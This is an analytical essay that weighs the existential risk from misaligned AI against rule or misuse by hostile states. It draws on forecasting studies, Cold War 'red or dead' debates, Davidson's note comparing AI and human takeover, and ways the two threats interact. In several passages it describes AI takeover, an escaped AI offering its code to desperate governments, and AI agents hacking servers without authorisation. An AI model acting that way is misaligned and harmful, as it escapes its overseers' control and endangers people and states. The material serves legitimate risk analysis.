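| **Misaligned AI** | | **10%** | **8%** |

Ord's gap of a hundred to one falls to about eleven to one with the cautious shares and 1.5 to one with the generous ones. The ranking is hard to reverse. Even if states were to blame for every engineered pandemic and everything in the "other" category, misuse by states would also have to account for nearly a quarter of the risk Ord assigns to AI before states ranked as the greater danger.

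As a rough check, his estimate that great-power war adds about 1.7 percentage points to the total implies a ratio of six to one, which is within the same range. The check is not independent, since the estimate comes from the same person, and part of the extra risk from war would come through AI. The sums in the table also ignore catastrophes with more than one cause.

The entry for lock-in is the weakest because hardly anyone has estimated its probability. Caplan did in 2008, giving a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5% a century, though the risk probably varies over time. He was also writing before anyone had worked out in detail how AGI could preserve a regime.

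The tournament gives a different result. Its superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 0.01%, far below Ord's 3.3% for existential catastrophe. Adding all of that risk to the risk from nuclear war barely changes the comparison, and AI is still 4.5 times as likely to cause extinction. At the lower threshold they gave engineered pathogens 0.8%, which would raise the states' total to 4.8% and widen their lead over AI. But these forecasts count only deaths, so they leave out both lock-in under a permanent tyranny and a future in which AI rules over a living but powerless humanity.

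The tournament's AI figure doesn't separate misuse from misalignment either. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths, so some would presumably have counted a plague that a government used AI to design as an AI catastrophe.

A newer study by the institute, from 2025, comes closer to measuring misuse. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated how language models might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the annual chance of one killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and thought certain AI milestones would raise it to 1.5%. Over ten years, that raises the chance from about 3% to 14%. The effect is large, but the estimate can't simply fill the gap in the row, because its threshold is far below a global catastrophe and it doesn't separate epidemics caused by governments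 from those caused by terrorists or accidents.

### Are the figures for AI too high?

James Fodor, whose estimate is in Aird's database, thought Ord had exaggerated the danger from AI about two hundredfold. He divided the danger into four steps: an AI would have to outperform people at essentially everything within a century, gain the power to dominate humanity, have a reason to do so, and then either kill everyone or keep control permanently. He gave the first step about a 50% chance and each later step a 10% chance.

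$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0005$$

That is 0.05%, half of Ord's figure for nuclear war, so it would reverse the ranking.

Fodor gave reasons for each step. He argued that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Stalin was far from the greatest mind of his generation, and rose through administrative ability and political scheming within an existing government. People often settle for a result that is good enough, and an AI might too. An AI that ruled humanity might also change its aims later, so its rule need not be a permanent disaster.

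When an estimate multiplies several steps, small changes to each one compound. If each 10% becomes 30%, which still makes each step unlikely, the answer rises 27-fold to 1.35%, more than ten times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Aird notes that Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind safety plan, criticised some of Fodor's inputs and offered substantially higher ones. Aird also points out that the estimate covers only one route to disaster. Fodor said that nobody should take his numbers very seriously and that he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

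In a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*, Thorstad argues more broadly that prominent estimates of existential risk from climate change, AI and engineered pandemics go well beyond the published evidence for them.

He may well be right about the size of the risks, but even greatly exaggerated estimates can rank them correctly. If Ord had overstated every danger tenfold, AI would fall to 1% and nuclear war to 0.01%, and the ratio between them would not change. Exaggeration could change the ranking only if Ord overstated AI more than the other risks. He quite likely did to some degree, because the case for AI risk has more speculative steps. He would have to have overstated AI a hundred times more than nuclear war to close the gap between them. On the shares above, a factor of between 1.5 and eleven would close the gap between AI and hostile states.

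### Can anyone forecast an unprecedented event?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can put a probability on a house fire because there have been many fires. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike because they understand how asteroids move. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no past cases and no tested theory, so they can rely only on their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people have presented the resulting guesses as measurements.

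Forecasters also cannot easily prove their skill at predicting rare events. Suppose someone gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this was 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the true chance of each disaster was 0.1%, it was about 90%. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the forecaster was ten times too pessimistic, and forecasts of human extinction can be checked against far fewer than 100 cases.

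Much of this applies to nuclear war too. Tournament teams disagreed about whether to count the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as two events, as one, or as none, on the grounds that the Second World War was so unusual. One team noted that the choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Others tried to count near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, but had to guess how close each came to nuclear war and how many remain secret. Governments plan for nuclear war despite this uncertainty. Doubts about the figures are a reason to distrust a precise ratio between the two dangers, but they don't show that either danger is small.

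Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't claim to know that the risk is small, want policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, partly because a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. Andreas Persbo, who directs the Open Nuclear Network, trusts numerical estimates more. In PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, he says that probabilities allow "a more precise understanding of potential threats". Probabilities are also useful for locating a disagreement. A critic of Ord's two multiplications, for example, can say which of the four numbers is wrong.

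### States have killed millions and misaligned AI has not

The historical record is very good evidence that states will go on killing people on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about the catastrophes in the table. Many people think the record settles the matter, because misaligned AI has done nothing comparable to the wars and famines that states have caused. But even the Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive, which is below the tournament's 10% threshold. And however great the danger of human extinction, the record could not include a case of it, because nobody would have survived to write it down.

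Nor does a clean record rule out much. Some forecasters used the *rule of three*, which states that if something has not happened in *n* years, one can be 95% confident that its annual probability is below about 3/*n*. In 2022 the world had gone 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, so the upper limit was

$$\frac{3}{77} \approx 3.9\% \text{ a year}$$

At that rate, the chance of at least one by 2100 would be 95%. The true rate is very probably lower, but the record alone can't show that.

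We can learn even less from the record about AGI, which either does not exist yet or has existed for a very short time. In July 1945 nuclear weapons had never killed anyone in war, but that didn't help predict the bombings that August. Still, someone who ranks states as the greater danger can fairly say that states have already shown they are able and willing to kill, whereas the danger from AI depends on a chain of argument. This is a good reason to be more confident in the estimates for states, but not to make them higher.

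### Why debate changed so few minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published analysis of the tournament, reports that after four months of discussion neither experts nor superforecasters had persuaded the other side much. Able people had studied the same arguments for months, with money at stake, and the two groups' estimates of AI risk still differed by a factor of eight, so at least one group must be badly wrong. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, since nobody would prove them wrong for decades.

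Some participants had more ordinary explanations for the failure to agree, which may partly reflect a tiring format. Commenting on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject by the time it came. Others' notes seemed hasty, and most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that anyone changes their mind about such complicated questions in a comment thread, and wished there had been calls. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

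Who took part may also have affected the estimates. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. One commenter guessed that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas, including AI catastrophe. The institute did not test this guess.

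Experts and superforecasters both considered AI much more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, even though they never agreed on how likely either was. They disagreed about which was more likely to cause a catastrophe, which is closer than extinction to the wars people remember. Their disagreement therefore makes it harder to rank the two risks for catastrophe than for extinction.

### How accurate the forecasters have been so far

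By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, none of them about global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

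Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Short-run accuracy had no significant link to a person's views on long-term risk, and the most accurate forecasters were neither the most worried nor the least. The overall results therefore don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about the danger. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, although that rule had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events and slow trends.

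The surprise about AI progress should probably still raise the superforecasters' estimates somewhat. After the tournament, 78 of them estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. With that assumption, their median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So part of the superforecasters' optimism came from doubting that AGI would arrive in time to do damage. They had given a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030. If they now expect AGI much sooner, their own answers imply that the extinction risk from AI is higher, and exceeds the risk from nuclear war by more, than they had estimated.

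However, faster progress does not necessarily mean greater danger. An AI that wins a mathematics medal earlier than expected may be no more likely to be misaligned. People will have less time to make it safe, but they may have better tools for doing so.

### Can precaution replace probabilities?

If the probability estimates are too shaky to rely on, one alternative is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The argument for putting misaligned AI first is then that extinction is worse than conquest.

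Choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad works only if a hostile state could not cause extinction. Suppose a country gives up advanced AI out of caution, and a hostile state builds it and loses control of it. The worst outcome is then extinction under either policy, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one. The rule also ignores probability, so it would forbid any experiment that could conceivably destroy the world, however implausible the scenario.

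Governments usually adopt something milder. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That is a good argument for acting on AI before anyone has proved it dangerous. But it also applies to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and permanent tyranny, which are also serious and mostly irreversible, and it doesn't rank any of these threats above the others.

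A precautionary approach also has to exclude dangers too far-fetched to act on, so it still depends on probability estimates. Suppose a government acts on any threat with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction this century. On the superforecasters' figures, AI qualifies and nuclear war does not. If the threshold is 1 in 2,000, both qualify, so the government's choice of threshold would settle the ranking.

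A ranking may need only the order of the estimates. The 2008 conference participants, Ord and the superforecasters all assessed both dangers, and all thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction or something close to it this century. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be because, as Aird warns, people who make such estimates have often read each other's. It also supports ranking AI only above nuclear war, not above everything a hostile state can do.

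## Would rule by a hostile state be as bad as rule by a misaligned AI?

Whether conquest or AI takeover would be worse is a separate question from how likely each is. The Cold War argument about whether it was better to be "red or dead" raised a similar question.

### Better red than dead?

In 1958 the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated in *The New Leader*, an American magazine, whether the West should risk nuclear war to avoid Communist rule. Russell, a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament in Britain, thought Communist domination of the world would be a smaller disaster than the extermination of humanity. If the Soviet Union refused to disarm by agreement, he wanted the West to disarm anyway. Hook, an American anti-communist, thought the West should keep its nuclear weapons and be willing to use them. Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 84936* (2004) lists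 two articles from that July, Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

By January 1962, according to The Harvard Crimson, the public had come to think of Russell as "better red than dead" Bertie. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that he had earlier proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, although historians dispute whether he wanted an attack or only the threat of one. The two positions are consistent if he thought humanity would survive a war against a country with few or no atomic bombs, but might not survive one between two countries with large arsenals.

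In a magazine symposium four years after the debate, Hook (1962) wrote that the Cold War was about human freedom, including the freedom to say "no" to tyranny. He rejected the choice between war and surrender as "patently absurd", since the balance of terror was already a third possibility. He warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". Another contributor had no patience with either slogan while other courses remained open (*The Cold War and the West*, 1962).

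The slogan "better red than dead" is most persuasive if life under Soviet rule would have been worth living and the rule would eventually have ended. McMahan thinks both were true. Most people in the Soviet bloc seemed to find life worth living. He suggests that Soviet domination might have been no worse for many people elsewhere than what they already had, and asks whether it was better to be a dissident in Poland or in Iran under the Shah.

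Hook was less confident that anyone could end such rule. He thought resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or still fighting him. A Communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters and threaten to destroy it if it refused. People who had disarmed to avoid annihilation would have the same reason to obey.

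But McMahan points out a weakness in the appeal to freedom, which is that people who would rather die than live under Soviet rule could still choose death after a surrender, whereas people who would rather live would have no choice in a nuclear war.

### Choosing between two disasters

The philosopher Gregory Kavka thought unilateral disarmament was more likely to lead to Soviet domination than deterrence was to lead to nuclear war, but that nuclear war would be the worse disaster. Under his *disaster avoidance principle* of 1980, which McMahan quotes, people who can rank the probabilities and the harms but have no reliable figures for either should choose the policy least likely to lead to any disaster. Kavka concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible.

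Under Kavka's principle, it hardly matters which disaster is worse, as long as both count as disasters. Suppose one policy carries a 10% chance of extinction and another a 20% chance of conquest. The principle favours the first policy. Someone who compared expected losses would favour the second if extinction was more than twice as bad as conquest.

McMahan found a gap in how Kavka applied the principle. Kavka assumed that nuclear war was less likely under deterrence than Soviet domination would be under disarmament. But either policy could lead to either disaster. In these invented figures, Kavka's assumption holds, because 10% is less than 12%, but disarmament is safer overall.

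| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Disarmament | 1% | 12% | 13% |

Someone who could only rank the four separate probabilities would not know this, because finding the safer policy means adding them up.

Kavka also accepted that if nuclear war was likely under deterrence, avoiding disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope" and people should try to limit the disaster instead. So his principle offers little guidance to someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone unless governments stop it. In the other direction, McMahan conceded that it might be rational to keep the deterrent if disarmament made Soviet domination nearly certain.

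Another way to do without numbers is to give priority to avoiding the very worst outcome, but earlier work proved that such rules cannot meet several reasonable conditions at once. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends these impossibility results to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, or where people cannot compare the values at stake, such as freedom and survival.

### What changes when the danger is AI

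Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials will reason about AI as the people who said "better dead than Red" reasoned about nuclear war. If falling behind a rival seems unacceptable, a government might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of its own AI. They compare this with the first atomic test. The physicist Arthur Compton thought that a chance of more than three in a million of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times as large. If three countries each took a 10% risk, independently of one another, the chance of at least one loss of control would be

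$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

Both outcomes in the old slogan may also be more final now than they were in 1958. Russell feared that nuclear war would exterminate humanity. Ord knows of no scientific pathway by which it would, but MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. McMahan wrote that Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever", but Hendrycks and colleagues think AI surveillance might produce "an unshakable totalitarian regime".

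People who consider AI the worse ruler usually argue that even a cruel tyrant wants people to exist, so that they can obey, admire or fear him, while a misaligned AI might want none of this. Human regimes also fall, because their rulers die or lose wars.

### The case for preferring an AI ruler

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares an AI that seizes the world with a person or small group that uses AI to seize it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI, leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. He calls the work a rough research note and says he has less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

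He first argues that people, on average, fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas the AI models of early 2025 struck him as patient, honest and kind. He thinks the models' training explains this. Evolution favoured ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. People can still benefit from selfishness during their own lives, because society cannot read their thoughts or watch them constantly. Developers, by contrast, reward a model for answers that seem helpful, honest and harmless, and they can monitor it much more closely.

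A reader commenting on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate the dangers of AI, cited several experiments with games that give this some support. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, an early model, GPT-3.5, cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. But in a longer game about giving, copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet built cooperative communities, while copies of GPT-4o ended up betraying one another. The reader also noted that the models had no money to lose, which makes generosity easier.

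Davidson doubts that kindness in today's models is a good guide to later ones, because future systems will probably learn much more from automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success alone. This could make an AI care about efficiency and steady progress more than about people. If such an AI took over, it might waste large parts of the future, though he still expects it to create a lot that people would value. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, after he wrote the note, fit this worry better than they fit his description of AI as humble and cooperative.

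### The selection effect

Even if AIs had better values than people on average, the relevant comparison is between the AIs that seize power and the people who do. Davidson expects both groups to have worse values than average. The drop from average could be larger for AIs, because nobody knows much about the values of future systems, which might be far better than human values or far stranger.

To see how this works, suppose values can be scored on a single scale, and scores for humans and AIs both follow a bell curve. Human scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1. AI scores have a higher mean, 0.5, but a standard deviation of 2. Only those who score below −1 seize power. For a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the average score below a cutoff *c* is

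$$\mu - \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *φ*(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and *Φ*(*z*) is the share of the curve below *z*. This gives

$$\text{humans: } 0 - 1 \times \frac{0.242}{0.159} \approx -1.5 \qquad \text{AI: } 0.5 - 2 \times \frac{0.301}{0.227} \approx -2.2$$

So AI has the better average overall but the worse average among those who seize power.

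The result depends on the invented figures. If AI values had the same spread as human values, the AIs that seized power would average about −1.4, slightly better than the humans. They would be worse if the standard deviation of AI values exceeded about 1.13. The cutoff also matters, because a person who wants to rule the world may have to be much more unusual than an AI with the same ambition. If only people below −3 would seize power, they would average about −3.3, well below the AIs' average.

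Davidson thinks the example is also partly wrong, because whether an agent seizes power depends more on its obedience than on its values. Anyone who judges actions only by their results has a reason to take over, even if they want good results. Most people don't try to because they are committed to cooperating and to respecting the law, property and other people's freedom. An AI that took over would have failed to learn this restraint, but it might still have learned to care about human welfare. Davidson therefore treats a takeover as strong evidence that an AI is disobedient but only moderate evidence that its values are bad.

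His reply can be added to the example. Suppose the least obedient 16% of humans and 23% of AIs seize power, which are the same shares as before. Let *r* be the correlation between obedience and good values, running from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect match). The average scores of those who seize power are then about

$$\text{humans: } -1.53r \qquad\qquad \text{AI: } 0.5 - 2.66r$$

If *r* is 1, the averages are the same as in the original example. AI does better than humans if *r* is below about 0.44. Nobody knows the real value of *r*. It would be low if obedience is especially hard to teach, as Davidson thinks it may be, and high if the same mistakes in training spoil both obedience and values.

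### Sadism and revenge

Davidson suspects that anyone who seized control of the world would probably have *dark triad* traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people. Such people often treat others badly because they gain from it. An unchallenged ruler with enormous wealth would have less to gain, so some would behave better once they were secure.

But a ruler who enjoyed cruelty, or wanted to punish an old enemy's entire nation, might keep people suffering indefinitely even if he had nothing else to gain. An AI with strange goals might kill people for their resources, but it would have no obvious reason to torture them, and developers will try not to train cruelty into it. This part of Davidson's argument seems stronger than his claim that AIs are nicer on average, because it holds even if AIs' goals turn out to be alien.

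Davidson also thinks it very important that an AI ruler would probably be more competent than a human one and so make fewer disastrous mistakes, for example in responding to threats. This seems a weaker reason to prefer AI, since the human ruler in his comparison would also have advanced AI, and he accepts that someone who followed its advice could do equally well.

### What the critics said

Davidson expects an AI to have goals that people would recognise, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AIs learn. A critic on LessWrong replied that trained systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, as when an agent trained to collect a coin ignored it. Another reader pointed out that people can sometimes still put an unintended goal into words. The critic accepted this but expected goals to become harder to understand as systems grew more complex,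 while admitting that this was only an intuition.

Another reader thought the argument was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and expected training that rewards results to make alignment much harder. If alignment is hard, an AI that takes over will probably have worse values, so the difficulty affects both the chance of a takeover and what follows it. A different reader cared about worlds in which alignment only just fails, because more work might change the outcome there. AIs in those worlds are more likely to have kept some human values.

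The sharpest disagreement was about extinction. The critic who doubted that AI goals would be recognisable also argued that an AI takeover was much more likely than a human takeover to kill everyone, since almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. One reply was that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Conquerors have always needed other people. Hitler, for example, protected his inner circle partly because he needed their help. The same reply held that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred.

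The critic answered that people's desires are mostly about other people, whether they want love or want everyone to cower. The other reader thought AI companions could eventually satisfy those desires. It is hard to know who is right, but someone who wants to humiliate a defeated enemy presumably wouldn't accept an AI in the enemy's place. If so, a tyrant might keep humanity alive partly to satisfy some of his cruellest desires.

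Davidson didn't persuade everyone that the ranking should change. One reader recalled that some LessWrong users had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. The reader added that the question had also been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale.

### From a dictator to a state

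Davidson's argument is about a person or small group, and the selection effect may be weaker for a state. A country could come to dominate the world because its companies were ahead in AI, without its leaders having planned to rule anyone else. In the example above, people who had not been selected at all would average 0, far better than the AIs that seize power. But a *hostile* state has gone through some selection, because its government is by definition willing to do grave harm, and politics tends to reward ambition.

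Rule by a hostile state is also less likely to leave everyone dead or in misery because a state has its own population. China's government would presumably want its 1.4 billion citizens to prosper even if it cared nothing for foreigners, whereas a dictator served entirely by machines might not care about anyone. But this does little to protect the people a state conquers. The Nazi government wanted Germans to prosper while it murdered millions of other people.

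Rulers of states have successors, too, and each succession is a chance for things to improve. Suppose each new leader has a 20% chance of being a reformer, independently of the others. The chance that ten in a row are not is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$$

A regime can become less cruel within a few years of its ruler's death, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin. But institutions can also preserve a founder's cruelty, and a party may promote only people who share its aims.

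AI could remove these differences. Once machines that obey a few leaders can replace soldiers, officials and workers, those leaders could ignore everyone else, and AI could make their rule permanent. A hostile state would then be ruled by the sort of small group Davidson has in mind. The same could happen in a democracy, and one LessWrong reader was not confident that the world would go well even if the US government controlled it with AGI. The harm from a state's victory therefore depends partly on whether power within that state remains divided.

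### Extinction, oppression and indifferent machines

An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Under what Bales calls disenfranchisement, people might live well on Earth, with nobody spying on them or punishing them, but have no say in the wider future. This outcome should be considered separately from extinction and from permanent oppression by a human regime, and how one ranks the three depends on what one values.

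| Moral assumption | Likely worst outcome |
|---|---|
| Only people now alive matter, and most would rather be oppressed than dead | Extinction |
| Future people matter too, and life under oppression would be worth living | Extinction |
| Future people matter too, and life under oppression would on balance be worse than no life | Oppression |
| Preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness | Oppression |
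| Freedom matters more than survival | Oppression |

For anyone who counts future people, a lot depends on whether life under the regime would be worth living on balance. Set the value of no life at 0 and of a good life at 1. If everyone under the regime has a life worth 0.3, oppression destroys 70% of the value of the future, and extinction destroys all of it. But suppose 90% of people have lives worth 0.2 and the other 10% suffer so badly that their lives are worth −3. The average is then

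$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times (-3) = -0.12$$

On these figures, extinction would be better than oppression, even though nine in ten people would be glad to be alive. Some people might reject a calculation that lets the suffering of a minority outweigh everyone else's wish to live. Others would say that no amount of ordinary happiness could make up for endless torture.

Some defenders of nuclear deterrence thought that considering future generations weakened the case against it. They argued that if humanity dies out, nobody exists to miss the future, whereas people born under a tyranny suffer. McMahan replies with an argument from Parfit. A world conquest would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, the conquest would not have made them worse off. Any objection to the tyranny on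 behalf of the distant future must therefore be that it makes the world worse, not that it harms particular people. McMahan thinks that, on this impersonal view, it matters more that future people exist than that they are free.

His reply does not apply if the regime makes lives worse than no life at all, since being born would then harm the people themselves. McMahan accepts that it would be wrong to bring someone into such a life. His earlier point about choice may also fail, because a government with total surveillance could stop people from ending their lives.

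McMahan also values the continuing development of human culture, which gives a reason to prefer indifferent machines to some tyrannies. Extinction would end that development, and a regime that banned new ideas might halt it. If the machines left people alone, those people could go on writing books and making discoveries, but they would have only a small part of what humanity might have had. Someone who cares mostly about how many people ever live well might therefore prefer a harsh human empire that eventually settled other planets.

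How long the oppression lasts can outweigh how bad it is. Suppose a regime has just a 1% chance of falling in any century. The chance that it survives 50,000 years is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

Fifty thousand years of this regime would be appalling for the people who live under it, but that is short compared with the billion years the Earth may remain habitable. Someone who takes that long view would consider even this regime much better than extinction if a good future followed. The argument fails if the regime can reduce the chance of its fall to zero, or if its replacement is no better.

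Davidson also assumes that a takeover should be judged by how much value the ruler would create with the resources of the universe, and some of his critics disagree. This value could include the lives and achievements of AIs, so a future without people might still be good. To someone who thinks a good future must include human beings, extinction would be a total loss even if the machines that caused it had excellent values.

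## Are misaligned AI and hostile states separate threats?

Misaligned AI and hostile states affect each other, which makes them harder to rank than independent dangers such as earthquakes and asteroid strikes. A government that fears its rivals may build AI carelessly, and an AI that nobody controls may start a war between governments. If many catastrophes would need both causes, the question of which danger is larger may not have a single answer.

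### Fear of a rival's AI

The best-known link between the two threats is that rivalry between states could lead to loss of control over AI. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time and money for alignment research and to make it harder for the United States and China to collaborate on it. They also expect more secrecy, which would hinder public debate about the risks. Even responsible governments would disagree about what was safe, and the least cautious one could decide the outcome for everybody.

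Fear of a rival's AI could also cause a war before anyone had lost control of an AI. States have sometimes fought preventive wars against rivals they expected to become too strong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a war is particularly plausible if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others. The balance of power would also be hard to judge, because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A cyberattack might have compromised a country's defences without its leaders knowing, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

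Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

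Disbelief in superintelligence reduces the danger from hostile states but increases the danger from misaligned AI. A government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously has little reason to attack a rival's data centres, but it also has little reason to guard against losing control of its own AI. Strong evidence that superintelligence was near could make the same government more careful with its own AI and also more willing to attack its rivals.

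### Handing decisions to machines

A race would probably speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Some leaders might then let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand is a precedent, which Nielsen describes as a system for launching a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. Several countries have recently given assurances that people will stay in charge of such decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, and think automation might appeal most to a weaker state that was losing ground.

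An AI might judge a crisis more calmly than a frightened president, but it might miss things that a person would notice. Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and strategy, suggests that an AI built to assume its opponents are rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy might also trick an AI, since people can still manipulate even the most advanced systems.

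AI can contribute to a crisis even when people make all the decisions. According to CNN's sources, cited in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, an American military analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into an intelligence report, which circulated widely within the military. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* adds that troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials realised the mistake.

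An anonymous source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". The Defense Department would not discuss specifics, and boarding the ship might not have led to fighting. Still, the episode came close to a confrontation that neither government seems to have wanted, and the AI involved had simply made an error. The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep people involved in military decisions would not have prevented the episode, because people were involved throughout and believed the report.

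### States as builders and hosts of misaligned AI

Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to seek power whatever its final goal. Rendall and colleagues add a political reason. Governments want AI that serves their own interests, so the most powerful systems will probably come from states trying to expand their influence. States that value power less are likely to lose influence to those that value it more. An AI trained to win power for its government would already be good at seeking it, which would make any flaw in its goals more dangerous.

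A government could also shelter an AI that had escaped from someone else. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, imagines a superintelligence sending its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments "who have little to lose and a lot to gain", and promising to help them dominate the world. The AI would need electricity, chips and protection, and the government would get a weapon it could not have built. Leaders who expected to lose power without help might accept even if they knew the AI was untrustworthy.

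This scenario requires a desperate government with enough computing power to run the system, and few such governments exist today. The alliance would also remove one of the AI's advantages over a state, because its opponents would know which country to threaten. If the country had nuclear weapons, though, its deterrent would protect the AI. The AI's opponents would then face a hostile state and a misaligned AI together, and it would be hard to say which was the threat.

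### Mistaking an AI's attack for a state's

Governments constantly attack one another's computers but usually keep these operations below the level that would provoke serious escalation, as Just Security, an online journal, points out. An AI agent that breaks into a network to pursue its own goal may not show the same restraint. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, warns that responsibility for an action becomes much harder to trace when large numbers of machines act for a few people.

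In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that this raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts that no politician had decided on.

Australia is an American ally, so the breach was never likely to start a war. Suppose instead that an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan. Washington would say that nobody had ordered the attack, but it would probably say the same if somebody had, so Beijing could learn little from the denial. The incident channel the two countries agreed on in 2026 would deliver the denial faster but wouldn't make it more believable. The company could let Chinese investigators examine the agent's records, though few governments would allow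 that during a crisis.

A government could also order an attack and blame it on a rogue AI. The more often AI agents attack on their own, the more plausible this excuse will sound.

### Does obedient AI make states more dangerous?

The links described so far suggest that making AI safer would also make war less likely. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment can increase the danger of misuse even as it reduces the danger of a takeover, because a dictator can't carry out a plan of conquest with an AI that ignores his orders.

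They don't think this trade-off is inevitable. An AI aligned with the interests of everyone its actions could affect would not oppress some of them on behalf of others. Alignment also comes in degrees, so researchers might align an AI well enough to prevent a takeover without making it reliable enough for conquest. But they might also end up with the worst combination, an AI obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order and still liable to escape control later.

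The trade-off also depends on whether an AI's goals change with its owner's. Under *static* alignment, the AI's goals match its owner's now but may not if the owner's goals change, while under *dynamic* alignment they continue to match. Dynamic alignment gives more protection against an AI takeover because the AI's goals don't diverge from its owner's. It also makes misuse easier, because the owner can rely on the AI throughout a long plan and change its orders along the way. *Corrigible* AI, which lets people correct it, has a similar weakness because a thief or a new dictator may be able to change its goals too.

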